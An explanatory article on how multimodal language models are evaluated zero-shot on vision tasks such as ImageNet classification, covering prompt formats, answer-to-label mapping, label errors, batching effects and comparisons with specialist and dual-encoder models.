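# Zero-shot evaluation of multimodal language models on standard vision-and-language tasks

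## What is tested, and what "zero-shot" means

Zero-shot evaluation of a multimodal language model means testing it on a task using only a prompt, without the tester training it further for that task. A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text and replies in text. OpenAI's GPT-4V, from September 2023, was an early example that many people used. Other examples are Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen-VL.

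Computer-vision researchers defined most of these tasks in the 2000s and 2010s, before the multimodal language models now tested on them were built. They collected photographs, paid people to add labels, outlines, captions or answers (the ground truth), and agreed on formulas for scoring a system's output against them. Most vision systems of that period gave their output in a form the formulas could use directly, such as a class number or the corners of a box. A multimodal language model writes sentences instead, so a tester has to decide how to ask the question and how to interpret the reply, and both decisions affect the score.

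### The systems in the comparisons

Most multimodal language models whose designs are public have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into an array of vectors, roughly one for each small patch. A connector, which can be as simple as a single trained matrix, converts those vectors to the size of the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes them together with the prompt and writes its reply piece by piece. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, connects the image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP to the language model Vicuna in this way. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4V.

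CLIP, from 2021, and the later SigLIP are dual-encoder models. One network turns an image into a vector, another turns a text into a vector of the same length, and the model outputs a number, the dot product of the two vectors, which is high when image and text match. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, pushing the vectors of true pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, the tester completes "a photo of a ..." with the name of each class and takes the class whose text scores highest. The model cannot generate text, so its answer always comes from the tester's list.

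A specialist model does one vision task. It takes an image and produces output in a fixed form. A classifier produces a score for each of its classes, a detector produces a set of boxes with class names and confidence values, and a segmenter assigns a class to every pixel.

In these tests, image generators take a prompt and an input image and return a new image. If the prompt asks for the cat in white and everything else in black, a tester can treat the result as an outline of the cat. Some multimodal language models also produce images, so the same product can be tested both as a language model and as an image generator.

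### The tasks and their datasets

According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), two yearly contests established much of the scoring. PASCAL VOC, which ran from 2005 to 2012, used 20 object categories. It counted a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, meaning the area where they overlap divided by the total area they cover, was at least 0.5. The ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010, used 1,000 classes and measured both top-1 accuracy, which counts only the system's best guess, and top-5 accuracy, which accepts the right label anywhere among its five best guesses.

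The table gives the usual datasets for each task. The sizes for Visual Genome, GQA, COCO, Flickr30k and VQAv2 come from *Constructing Multilingual Visual-Text Datasets Revealing Visual Multilingual Ability of Vision Language Models* (Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues, 2024).

| Task | Output | Usual datasets | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | Name of the main object | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Top-1 or top-5 accuracy |
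| Object detection | A box and a class for each object | PASCAL VOC (20 classes), COCO (328,000 images) | Average precision at a set IoU |
| Semantic segmentation | A class for every pixel | PASCAL VOC, ADE20K, COCO | Mean IoU over classes |
| Scene understanding | Name of the setting, or an answer about it | Places365; scene questions in MME and SEED-Bench | Accuracy |
| Relations | Statements such as "cat on desk", or answers about them | Visual Genome (108,000 images), GQA (113,000 images) | Recall of true statements; accuracy |
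| Image-text matching | A fit score, or a choice between texts | Flickr30k (30,000 images), COCO Captions, Winoground | Recall among the top results; accuracy |
| Captioning | A sentence | COCO Captions, Flickr30k | Overlap with human captions |
| Visual question answering | A short answer | VQAv2 (265,000 images, 1.1 million questions), GQA | Agreement with human answers |

Datasets stay in use for a long time. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (October 2026) still tested retrieval on Flickr30k and COCO Captions, which date from 2014 and 2015.

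### From a photograph to a score

Every task is measured in the same four steps. The tester gives the model an image and a prompt, and the model returns a free-form output. A rule called the output mapping then converts that output into a label, box or number, which a metric compares with the ground truth. For a specialist model, the output mapping is trivial because the output already has the right form.

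A wide photograph of a desk might show an open laptop in the middle, a coffee mug beside it and a tabby cat asleep at the far left. ImageNet has classes for all of these things, including several kinds of cat, but it gives each photograph only one label. In this example, the label is "tabby".

Preprocessing can change the image before the model receives it. CLIP's standard preprocessing shrinks the picture until its shorter side measures 224 pixels and keeps only the central square. If a photo labelled as a cat has a laptop in the centre and the cat at the edge, the crop can remove the cat, and "laptop" is marked wrong even though it is the best answer for what remains. The prompt also varies. A tester can let the model name the object freely, offer four names to choose from, or list all 1,000 classes, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tries all three on the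 same task. A choice between "tabby", "cello", "bagel" and "fire engine" is easy even for a weak model, but a choice between four kinds of cat is not. Testers also adjust their wording after reading the replies. *Gemini vs GPT-4V* (Qi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) took prompts from an earlier study of GPT-4V and reworded them for Gemini where the originals worked badly. This may have been fairer, since the prompts already suited GPT-4V, but it gave Gemini help that a fixed protocol would not have.

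Free-form output can vary between runs because language models normally pick their words with some randomness. One run may give "a cat" and the next "a tabby cat sleeping beside a laptop". *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations* (2026) switches this sampling off, clears the model's context before every query, and applies the same cropping and resolution rules to all four models. Some replies contain no answer. Qi and colleagues found that Gemini would not recognise certain pictures with faces or medical content, and anyone scoring a test would have to decide whether to count such a refusal as an error or a missing value.

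The reply "a cat" scores zero if the output mapping requires the exact class name. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* instead uses a text encoder to turn a free answer into a vector, then picks the class name with the nearest vector. This could match "a cat" to "tabby" or "Egyptian cat", depending on the encoder. A human reader would probably accept the answer. The reply "a laptop" is also true of the photograph, but all these methods mark it wrong if only one label is accepted.

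The last part of a test is its metric, and the choice of metric can change the result. A specialist classifier ranks all 1,000 classes, so it can be scored on top-5 accuracy without extra work, while a model that replies with one name has only one chance. For detection, suppose the true box around the cat is 100 pixels square and the model's box is the same size but 30 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap in 7,000 pixels and together cover 13,000, so the IoU is about 0.54. That counts as a correct detection in PASCAL VOC but as a miss under a stricter threshold of 0.75.

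Detection and segmentation need more preparation than naming, because many of these models are available only through an interface that returns text. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) handles this with prompt chains, which are fixed series of simple questions whose answers combine into a box, mask or map. It reports that the choice of chain affects the results, though less for better models. Sensitivity to the prompt may well shrink as models improve, so measurements from a 2024 model are a poor guide to how sensitive a current one is.

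### What "zero-shot" can claim

Researchers attach several claims to the word, and they differ a good deal in strength.

In its weakest sense, "zero-shot" means that the tester has done no training for the test. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) uses the word this way, for a model that answers an unseen question or performs a new task without additional training, and contrasts it with in-context learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples. The "strictly zero-shot" conditions in *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations* also concern what the testers do, such as using identical prompts and settings for every model. The boundary with in-context learning is not entirely sharp. When *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* lets a model name objects freely, the model gets no additional training, but the prompt includes a few sample predictions that show how specific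 the expected names are.

A stronger claim is that the model has never trained on the benchmark's own training split. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* provides a clear example from audio. It fine-tunes a model on 45,178 pairs of sounds and captions from one collection, AudioCaps, and reports zero-shot retrieval on another, Clotho. The model has had plenty of training in matching sounds to captions, but none on Clotho.

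The strongest zero-shot claim is that the model has not been trained on that kind of task with any dataset. Few results for multimodal language models can support this claim.

CLIP made the term "zero-shot" widespread in vision, using it to refer to unseen datasets. Before CLIP, the term usually referred to unseen classes in image classification. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, traces the idea to 2013, when Richard Socher and co-authors at Stanford trained a model on CIFAR-10, a small ten-class dataset, and showed that it could predict two classes it had not seen. By 2016, Ang Li and co-authors at FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory, were transferring a model to whole existing datasets, including ImageNet. By OpenAI's account, they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so the term was used loosely even then. CLIP raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 11.5% to 76.2%.

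Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, write that this result moved the goal from unseen classes to unseen tasks entirely. That goes further than the 2021 CLIP paper, which used unseen datasets as a stand-in for unseen tasks. A model can be tested on an unseen dataset without being tested on an unseen task. CLIP was trained to predict which caption belongs to which image, so when it matches captions to photographs on Flickr30k, the dataset may be new but the task is the one it trained on. Classifying ImageNet pictures is less like its training, although CLIP still does it by picking the best caption of the form "a photo of a ...".

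For a closed model such as GPT-4V, an outsider can verify only the claim about the tester, because the developer has rarely published what went into the training data. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe how researchers who can't inspect web-scale training data have resorted to audits after the fact, such as searches for overlapping strings of words. An audit can refute the claim that a dataset was unseen if it finds test items, but finding none doesn't prove the claim. Outsiders can check what open models were trained on, and the answer is sometimes clear. LLaVA's training data included conversations that GPT-4 wrote from COCO captions, and Qwen2-VL's included coordinates of boxes around objects.

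### A nine-task battery rated by native speakers

Atuhurra and colleagues put GPT-4V through a battery that covers most of the tasks in the table, in English, Japanese, Swahili and Urdu. Each item pairs an image with the full text of the article it came from, usually on the news site Wikinews. The researchers collected 1,000 pairs in ten categories such as animals, food and events, and drew 20 at random from each, which makes 200 per language. (Their own tables count 207, and only 100 for Urdu.)

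A single prompt contains the article, the image and all the questions. GPT-4V has to list and categorise the objects, describe the scene, identify relations between things, divide the image into labelled regions and write a detailed description. It then has to find the part of the article that matches the image and the part that is unrelated to it, mark every entity in the text, and say which places appear and whether they are famous. It gives a rationale for each answer and rates its confidence from 1 to 5 at the end. The test is zero-shot in the usual sense because the prompt contains no worked answers, although the researchers describe it as in-context learning.

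Two native speakers of each language then rated the answers from 1 to 5; they could see the image, the article and the rationale. Rescaled to percentages, the average ratings were 94.81% for English, 90.56% for Urdu, 88.09% for Japanese and 83.57% for Swahili. Object recognition in English reached 99.20%. The lowest English result was 81.95%, for entity extraction, which does not depend on the image as the prompt is worded.

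A native speaker can tell whether a Swahili description is coherent and fits the picture, which metrics of word overlap don't measure well. The raters also noticed that GPT-4V often copied out whole sentences when it had to mark entities. Because the same people judged all nine tasks within a language, a large difference between two tasks probably reflects a real difference in performance. Differences between languages are harder to interpret because the raters were different people and the articles had gone through translation software that native speakers scored at only 65.75% for Swahili, against 81.20% for Urdu.

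The percentages also differ from the accuracies in the table above because they are rescaled average ratings. A result of 94.81% corresponds to an average of about 4.7 or 4.8 out of 5, depending on how one rescales, not to about 95 correct answers in 100. For object recognition, the raters had no list of the objects in a photograph when they judged whether GPT-4V had found them all, and someone who has just read a fluent description can easily overlook what it omits. For segmentation, GPT-4V lists regions in words without giving their boundaries, so IoU cannot be computed. A high rating there means that GPT-4V can name the sky and the road, but the test does not measure whether it can separate them pixel by pixel.

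The self-ratings are no better as evidence. GPT-4V gave its English answers an average confidence of 4.826 out of 5 (96.5%), and the researchers concluded that it was overconfident. But that confidence is less than two percentage points above the human raters' score. The model was hardly overconfident if the raters were right, but it may have been badly overconfident if they were too generous, and only an independent answer key could show which is true.

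The lack of an answer key also made it hard to assess a second model. The researchers treated GPT-4V's rated answers on relations as the ground truth, fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5 on 100 of the pairs, and measured how closely its answers matched GPT-4V's. The average match was 0.18. The two models gave different answers, but this score can't distinguish between LLaVA being wrong and LLaVA describing a different but real relation in the same picture.

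*VLURes* (Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by mostly the same team, drops entity extraction and tests ten models on about 1,000 image-text pairs per language. A judge model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, does most of the scoring. It grades each response using the image, the text and the criteria, but no reference answer. In the English zero-shot results, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite leads GPT-4o-mini by 3.6 or 3.7 points on all eight tasks. The gap would normally vary more across abilities as different as naming objects and spotting irrelevant text, so it is doubtful that the scores measure the tasks separately. The human baseline is also odd, at 93.8% to 99.0% on seven tasks but only 81.9% on visual question answering, where GPT-4o got 89.4%. The researchers suspect fatigue or human error, but the judge could also have preferred the model's way of answering, and neither explanation can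 be checked without a reference answer.

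## Object recognition: from a free answer to a class label

ImageNet has an answer key, which the nine-task battery lacked. Testers can map a multimodal language model's reply to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in several ways, and the choice of method can change the same model's score by about 25 points.

The most detailed comparison of these methods is *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, which researchers at the Czech Technical University in Prague published in March 2026. They tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and four open models: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, LLaVA-OneVision and PaliGemma 2. They left out GPT-5 because of persistent problems with its API. Their results are therefore better evidence of how much the method matters than of how well the newest models recognise objects.

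### Choosing from four names or from a thousand

In the multiple-choice format, the prompt offers a few class names, usually four, made up of the correct label and distractors. The model replies with a letter, so scoring needs no interpretation. In closed-world classification, the prompt lists every class and asks for the one that best describes the main object. In open-world classification, the prompt has no list. The Prague prompt asks for the most specific label that fits the dominant object and gives examples such as "blue morpho butterfly".

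The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends almost entirely on its distractors. The researchers drew some distractors at random and chose others because their names were closest to the correct class name according to BERT, a text encoder. For the hardest set, they used the classes that EVA-02, a specialist classifier trained on ImageNet, most often confuses with the correct one. Similar names do not always make a question hard. For "computer keyboard", choosing by name gives "typewriter keyboard", which is easy to mistake for the right answer, but for "lens cap" it gives "swimming cap" and "shower cap", which are easy to rule out.

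The table gives accuracy against the original labels on 625 images, one from each of 625 classes.

| Model | Random distractors | Similar names | Classes EVA-02 confuses | All 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 88.6% | 79.9% | 42.6% |

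The four models are 32 points apart with the full list, but with random distractors they are within 0.4 points of each other, which is too close to rank them.

Random distractors also hide errors in the labels. The researchers later found that 36 of the 625 images had a single correct label that differed from ImageNet's. GPT-4o was marked wrong on only two or three images in the whole random-distractor test, so it must have picked ImageNet's incorrect label for nearly all of those 36, presumably because the other three options were worse. When the prompt offered ImageNet's label, the corrected label and two random classes, GPT-4o chose the corrected label for 52% of these images. A score near 100% in this format means only that a model can rule out irrelevant options, which is much easier than recognising the object.

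This partly explains why earlier studies disagreed. According to the Prague study, Huan Liu and colleagues used multiple choice with up to 26 options in *Revisiting MLLMs* (2024) and concluded that newer models approach or surpass CLIP-like systems. Harder distractors, chosen for their similar names, lowered Qwen2-VL's score by only 2.3 points in their single run. In the Prague tests, distractors of that kind lowered scores by 3.8 to 10.7 points, depending on the model.

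### Answers that are not on the list

A model given the full list of class names can still answer with something outside it. On 31,250 images, the share of out-of-list answers was 0.9% for InternVL3.5, 5.3% for GPT-4o, 10.5% for Qwen3-VL and 26.8% for LLaVA-OneVision. PaliGemma 2 could not be tested because the list is too long for its prompt. Many out-of-list answers are reasonable. About 35% of GPT-4o's contained only words from one of the class names, as if it had shortened the name, and another 6% amounted to "I don't know". On photographs that show nothing from ImageNet's classes, where an out-of-list answer may be the most accurate one possible, the rate rises to 16.4% for GPT-4o and 42.5% for LLaVA-OneVision.

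Strict scoring marks all of these answers wrong. For open-world answers, and for closed-world answers that are not on the list, the researchers instead map each answer to the class name with the nearest text vector. They make each class vector more stable by putting the class name into several sentence templates and averaging the resulting vectors. The nearest class is the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the answer's vector (the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths).

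The next table shows the effect on all 31,250 images, again with ImageNet's original labels.

| Model | Closed-world, exact name required | Closed-world with mapping | Open-world with mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| PaliGemma 2 | not possible | not possible | 37.1% |

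LLaVA-OneVision gains 9 points from mapping and another 9 when the list is removed, so the long list seems to lower its accuracy. GPT-4o and InternVL3.5, however, do better with the list. PaliGemma 2's low score needs a caveat because the model received its standard instruction to describe the image, which does not ask for a specific class name.

Excluding photographs with no valid ImageNet label, mapping assigns a correct class to 23.4% of GPT-4o's out-of-list answers and 40.4% of LLaVA-OneVision's. The published rates are higher, at 33.6% and 44.5%, because they include these photographs, for which the researchers' scoring accepts any answer. The accuracy gains in the table are unaffected, since they use the original labels.

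The choice of text encoder can also reverse a conclusion. The researchers tried three encoders on Qwen3-VL's open-world answers, with and without templates, and accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 68.7%. Qwen3-VL does better without the list than with it when the best encoder is used, but with Sentence-BERT, an older encoder that Conti and colleagues had used, its open-world score is 60.4% even with templates, which is below its strict closed-world score. The researchers also picked the best encoder for each model by its accuracy on the same images, which slightly favours the mapped results. For GPT-4o, the two best encoders differ by only 0.6 points, so the choice between them matters little.

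Conti and colleagues had studied free naming the year before, in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025). According to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, they scored answers in several ways, including searching the answer for the class name and comparing the vectors of the two texts, and found vector matching the most effective. They did not test the models on ImageNet or compare them with dual-encoder and specialist models. The Prague researchers adopted the idea and added the ImageNet test and the comparisons.

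One way to prevent out-of-list answers, instead of repairing them, is to number the classes in the prompt and ask for a number. The models then almost never answer outside the list, but accuracy drops by 4 points for GPT-4o, 16 for Qwen3-VL and 35 for LLaVA-OneVision, which gets only 7.7% right. Another way is to compute the probability the model assigns to each class name and take the most probable. That requires access to the model's word probabilities and about 1,000 times as much computation on ImageNet.

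Another problem with nearest-neighbour mapping is that it assigns every answer to a class, even "I don't know". *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations* (June 2026) avoids this by setting a minimum similarity. The researchers ask four open models to name the object in a marked box with a single word. For ADE20K, whose roughly 3,000 labels don't fit in the prompt, they map the word to the nearest label only if the cosine similarity is at least 0.60, and otherwise count it as "unknown". They report the share of unknowns beside the accuracy, so readers can tell whether a model names things wrongly or gives answers that fit no label. However, they chose 0.60 because it agreed best with the ground truth, so the procedure depends partly on the correct answers. For the smaller datasets, they count any reply of more than one word as "unknown", however sensible it is.

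### New labels for old photographs

Even with a perfect mapping, the errors in ImageNet itself would remain. Earlier audits estimated that about 20% of the labels in its validation set have problems and that 15% to 21% of the images show objects from more than one class. The Prague researchers therefore relabelled all 50 validation images in each of 625 classes. Trained annotators marked every ImageNet class they found in an image, or marked that there was none. The researchers excluded most wild animals, which non-experts can't reliably tell apart, but kept about 120 dog breeds.

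The annotators confirmed the old label as the only correct one for 51.8% of the images. For another 34.4% they kept it and added others. They replaced it with a single different label for 6.1% and with several different labels for 3.5%. The remaining 4.3%, or 1,345 images, contain nothing from the 1,000 classes.

Scoring has to change when an image can have several correct labels. Let L be the set of labels that the annotators gave an image. The researchers first enlarge L with classes that they treat as equivalent, because photographs can't separate them: "laptop" and "notebook computer", for instance, or "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Call the enlarged set L*. For n images the accuracy is then

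accuracy = (1/n) × (a₁ + a₂ + ... + aₙ)

where aᵢ is 1 if the prediction for image i is in its set L*, or if the annotators found no valid label for it, and 0 otherwise. A model still gives one answer per image, but any of the objects present will do. In the desk photograph from the first section, "laptop", "coffee mug" and "tabby" would all be correct.

Every multimodal model gains from the change, but the specialist models trained on ImageNet gain very little. The table shows the better of each multimodal model's closed-world and open-world results, both with mapping.

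| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | Multimodal | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Multimodal | 62.0% | 70.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | Multimodal | 64.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | Dual-encoder | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Specialist | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| EVA-02 | Specialist | 90.1% | 90.0% |

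The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrinks from 13.7 points to 7.7. Part of that could be an artefact, since the formula counts the 1,345 unlabelled images as correct for every model, which compresses differences. The effect on the new gap is small: leaving those images out lowers GPT-4o to 81.6% and EVA-02 to 89.6%, a gap of 8.0 points. Their contribution to the old gap is less clear. But even if EVA-02 had reproduced the old label on every one of them and GPT-4o on none, the old gap on the remaining images would have been almost 10 points, so at least some of the narrowing is real.

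The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 depends on the type of image. On images where the annotators kept the original label as the only correct one, GPT-4o scores 86.1% on the new labels and EVA-02 96.4%. On images where they replaced it with a single different label, GPT-4o leads by 38.3% to 26.8%. EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's training labels, which share the quirks of the test labels, so it probably learned some of the mistakes too. Better labels mainly remove an unfair advantage that EVA-02 had on images whose labels changed.

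The new labels may have their own bias. To help annotators remember the 1,000 classes, the annotation tool showed the 20 classes that computer models rated most likely for each image. This probably prevented many omissions, but annotators are more likely to tick a class they see on the screen than to think of one that isn't there, so the labels may favour the classes those models tend to recognise. Suggestions from ImageNet classifiers or dual-encoder models would favour similar systems and make the gap to GPT-4o look larger than it is, while suggestions from multimodal models would make it look smaller. Relabelling a sample without suggestions would show how large the effect is.

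The researchers' second round of annotation suggests that it may not be negligible. Annotators reviewed the 2,972 images whose old label had disappeared. For each image, they saw the old label, the new labels, and the answers from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, in random order and without sources. GPT-4o had given a valid answer that conflicted with the new labels on about half of these images. In about half of those cases, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to theirs. GPT-4o's accuracy on the reviewed images rose from 34% to 55%.

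The researchers conclude that GPT-4o can help to find labelling errors, which seems right. The annotators decided that the first round had been completely wrong for 50.6% of the disputed images with one label. But we can't tell from the second round how often GPT-4o was correct, because people may accept a plausible answer that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The 82.4% in the table is based on the first-round labels, so it doesn't include the gain from the second round, and the annotators overturned those labels in many of the hardest cases.

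An expert has labelled a small part of the excluded wildlife, 159 images from four classes of the weasel family (weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret). ImageNet's own labels agree with the expert's on only 70.4% of them, and nearly all the images labelled "black-footed ferret" show domestic ferrets. Under the expert's labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rises from 64.2% to 84.3% and EVA-02's from 73.6% to 80.5%. This puts GPT-4o ahead by six images, which is too few to support a conclusion. SigLIP 2 does better than either, at 91.8%. GPT-4o recognised only 18% of the polecats, so its good average depends on the other three classes.

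Faulty labels can also make a dual-encoder model score higher with an inaccurate class description than with an accurate one. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested how SigLIP 2's accuracy depends on the wording of the class descriptions. For "polecat", the template "a origami ..." scored 84%, while no other template scored above 52%. ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats, and only 32% of the images labelled "polecat" show a polecat at all.

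Wording also affects accuracy across the whole dataset. With ImageNet's original class names and no template, SigLIP 2 scores 81.1% on the validation set. With the names OpenAI rewrote for CLIP, it scores 83.5%, and averaging over eight templates raises this to 85.1%. Researchers developed the wording behind this four-point gain with ImageNet in mind. A multimodal model given the class list in a plain prompt gets less of this help, although the Prague researchers did give their models improved class names.

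### Why the first comparisons looked so bad

Two years earlier, the gap had seemed much wider. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, tested ten multimodal models on ImageNet and three smaller datasets. With all of ImageNet's class names in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 60.6%, Gemini 1.0 Pro 56.0% and Claude 3 Opus 51.1%. CLIP scored 74.8%, and EVA-CLIP, a stronger dual-encoder model, 79.2%. The full list was too long for most of the seven public models. Without a list, the best of them, a version of LLaVA-NeXT, scored 32.3%. This was puzzling because the LLaVA models are built on CLIP's image encoder but do far worse than CLIP.

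The researchers tested the possible causes, mostly on LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. Rewording the question changed its ImageNet score by about three points. Choosing the most probable class name instead of letting the model answer freely raised the score from 22.8% to 35.3%. Also correcting for names that are probable even without the image raised it to 47.6%, still 27 points below CLIP.

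The researchers then checked whether the language model loses the visual information. They left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on the vectors from its last layer. It reached 77.1% accuracy, against 85.2% for the same kind of classifier on CLIP's output. Most of the information was still there, but the model wasn't turning it into the right words. The model could also learn the task through text generation. When the researchers trained only the connector between the image encoder and the language model on ImageNet, LLaVA-1.5 answered with the right class 85.7% of the time.

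The remaining possible explanation was the training data. LLaVA-1.5's data is public, so they counted how often each class name occurs in it. The model scored 82.7% on ImageNet classes with more than 10,000 occurrences and 3.0% on classes with fewer than 10. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76. For CLIP, over the same classes and counts, it was -0.13, so the common classes aren't simply easier to see. The correlation in LLaVA-1.5 also disappeared after training on ImageNet. On the three smaller datasets, training on captions that mentioned the class worked nearly as well as training on classification questions. On flowers, for example, accuracy was 92.0% with captions and 97.6% with questions.

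This is good evidence that LLaVA-1.5 had too little training in connecting pictures with class names. It is weaker evidence that the model couldn't recognise the rare classes, because Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact class name. A model that has seen "crampfish" twice in training is unlikely to write the word, even if it recognises the fish. The frequency count and the scoring rule both depend on the exact class name, so part of the correlation may reflect vocabulary. Training on ImageNet would remove that part too, since it teaches the official names along with the objects.

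When the researchers also accepted synonyms, such as "electric ray" for "crampfish", scores rose by only 1.7 to 3.3 points, which rules out simple differences in naming as the main cause. Accepting synonyms doesn't help with answers that are correct but too general, such as "fish", or with long official names that nobody would produce unprompted. In Stanford Cars, for example, class names include the make, model and year. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.1% on it when naming cars freely and 58.2% when choosing from the list, so string matching captured almost none of its ability to identify cars.

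It is hard to say how much of the difference between the 2024 and 2026 results is due to mapping. The Prague researchers attribute the poor open-world scores in earlier work to string matching. But they also used newer models and asked for the most specific label possible, while Zhang and colleagues asked only what type of object was in the photo. Applying both scoring rules to the same answers would show how much mapping matters.

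The gap between models also depends on how many classes are listed. To include public models in a closed-world test, Zhang and colleagues gave them random subsets of the classes that always contained the right one. With 100 classes, LLaVA-1.5 scored 46.6% and CLIP 92.7%, a gap of 46 points. The gap was about 16 points with 20 classes and under 6 with two. But LLaVA-1.5's error rate relative to CLIP's rose as the list got shorter, from about 7 times as high with 100 classes to 28 times with two. A result for 100 classes therefore can't stand in for one with 1,000. Random subsets also leave out most of the classes that a model would confuse with the right one.

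For some models, the short lists didn't measure recognition. BLIP-2, an early multimodal model, got 14.3% right when choosing between two ImageNet classes, where random guessing would get 50%. It must often have given an answer that was neither of the two names.

Naming the right class matters for other tasks too. Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions that require the class without asking for it, such as where the animal in the picture comes from. GPT-4 Turbo answered 61.2% correctly from the image. It answered all of them correctly when told the class, because the researchers had kept only questions it could answer that way. Training LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet together with its original data raised its score on these questions by 11.8 points, to 49.8%. Training on ImageNet alone lowered its score to 30.6%, so the model had learned the names but lost some of its ability to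 answer questions.

The frequency explanation is hard to check on closed models such as GPT-4o because outsiders can't inspect their training data. The higher scores since 2024 are consistent with developers training on more images with more specific descriptions, but better image encoders or larger language models could also have produced them.

### Robustness, and several images in one prompt

*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), reports closed-world results for seven multimodal models on ImageNet and several of its variants. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure. Other variants add noise, blur and similar damage to the images. ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 of the classes, and ImageNet-Sketch has drawings. For comparison, the researchers included the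 dual-encoder model OpenCLIP and Model Soups, a specialist model trained on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Corrupted images | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups | 90.9% | 84.2% | not reported | 95.5% | 74.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 84.4% | 78.3% | 67.0% | 93.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 71.6% | 62.5% | 84.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 75.8% | 55.7% | 82.1% | 69.4% |
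| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | 69.8% | 56.1% | 71.4% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 54.5% | 40.8% | 70.4% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 47.0% | 37.2% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5% | 49.4% | 38.9% | 66.3% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.2% | 48.2% | 34.5% | 65.1% | 47.1% |

GPT-4o scores 13.7 points below the specialist on ImageNet, the same gap as between GPT-4o and EVA-02 in the Prague study before relabelling. This agreement is reassuring because the two groups used different prompts and image sets.

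GPT-4o's lead over the other multimodal models doesn't come from easy photographs alone. On damaged images, GPT-4o loses 14.7 points, OpenCLIP loses 17.4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet loses 22. On drawings, GPT-4o loses 9.9 points and Model Soups loses 16.7, which cuts the specialist's lead roughly in half. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes to confuse, so the high scores on it don't show that paintings are easier than photographs.

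Surprisingly, o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 55.9%, 21 points below the older GPT-4o. To save money, the researchers put 100 images in each prompt and asked for all the labels at once, having seen no significant loss of accuracy from this in early trials. When they later varied the number of images per prompt on 500 ImageNet images, o4-mini did substantially worse with larger batches at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Two related models, o1 and o3, did better with larger batches. On a subset of 1,000 images, o3 scored 78.0%, o1 77.9% and GPT-4o 76.7%, differences too small to rank them. The score for o4-mini therefore partly reflects how well it keeps track of 100 images, and understates how well it could label one at a time.

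The Prague researchers found similar differences with much smaller batches. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL each scored nearly the same with one, five or ten images per prompt. LLaVA-OneVision fell from 42.6% with one image to 34.9% with five and 27.2% with ten, and it did worst on the later images in a batch. The researchers then tested it with single images to keep the comparison fair. Using the same batch size for all models can heavily penalise one of them.

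Accuracy also depends on which images share a prompt. When all ten came from the same class, models tended to give every image the same label. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%. This inflation is larger than most differences between models in the table above. A tester could create such batches by accident, because people often store ImageNet with one folder per class, and a program that reads the folders in order will group the images by class.

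### When the classes look alike

ImageNet includes both easy and hard distinctions, while datasets of bird species, car models or aircraft variants contain almost only hard ones. For these classes, the name alone may not help if it was rare in the model's training data. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025) replace the names with short descriptions of what each class looks like, which they present in three ways. For the crested auklet, a seabird, the description mentions a bright orange beak and a tuft of feathers on the head.

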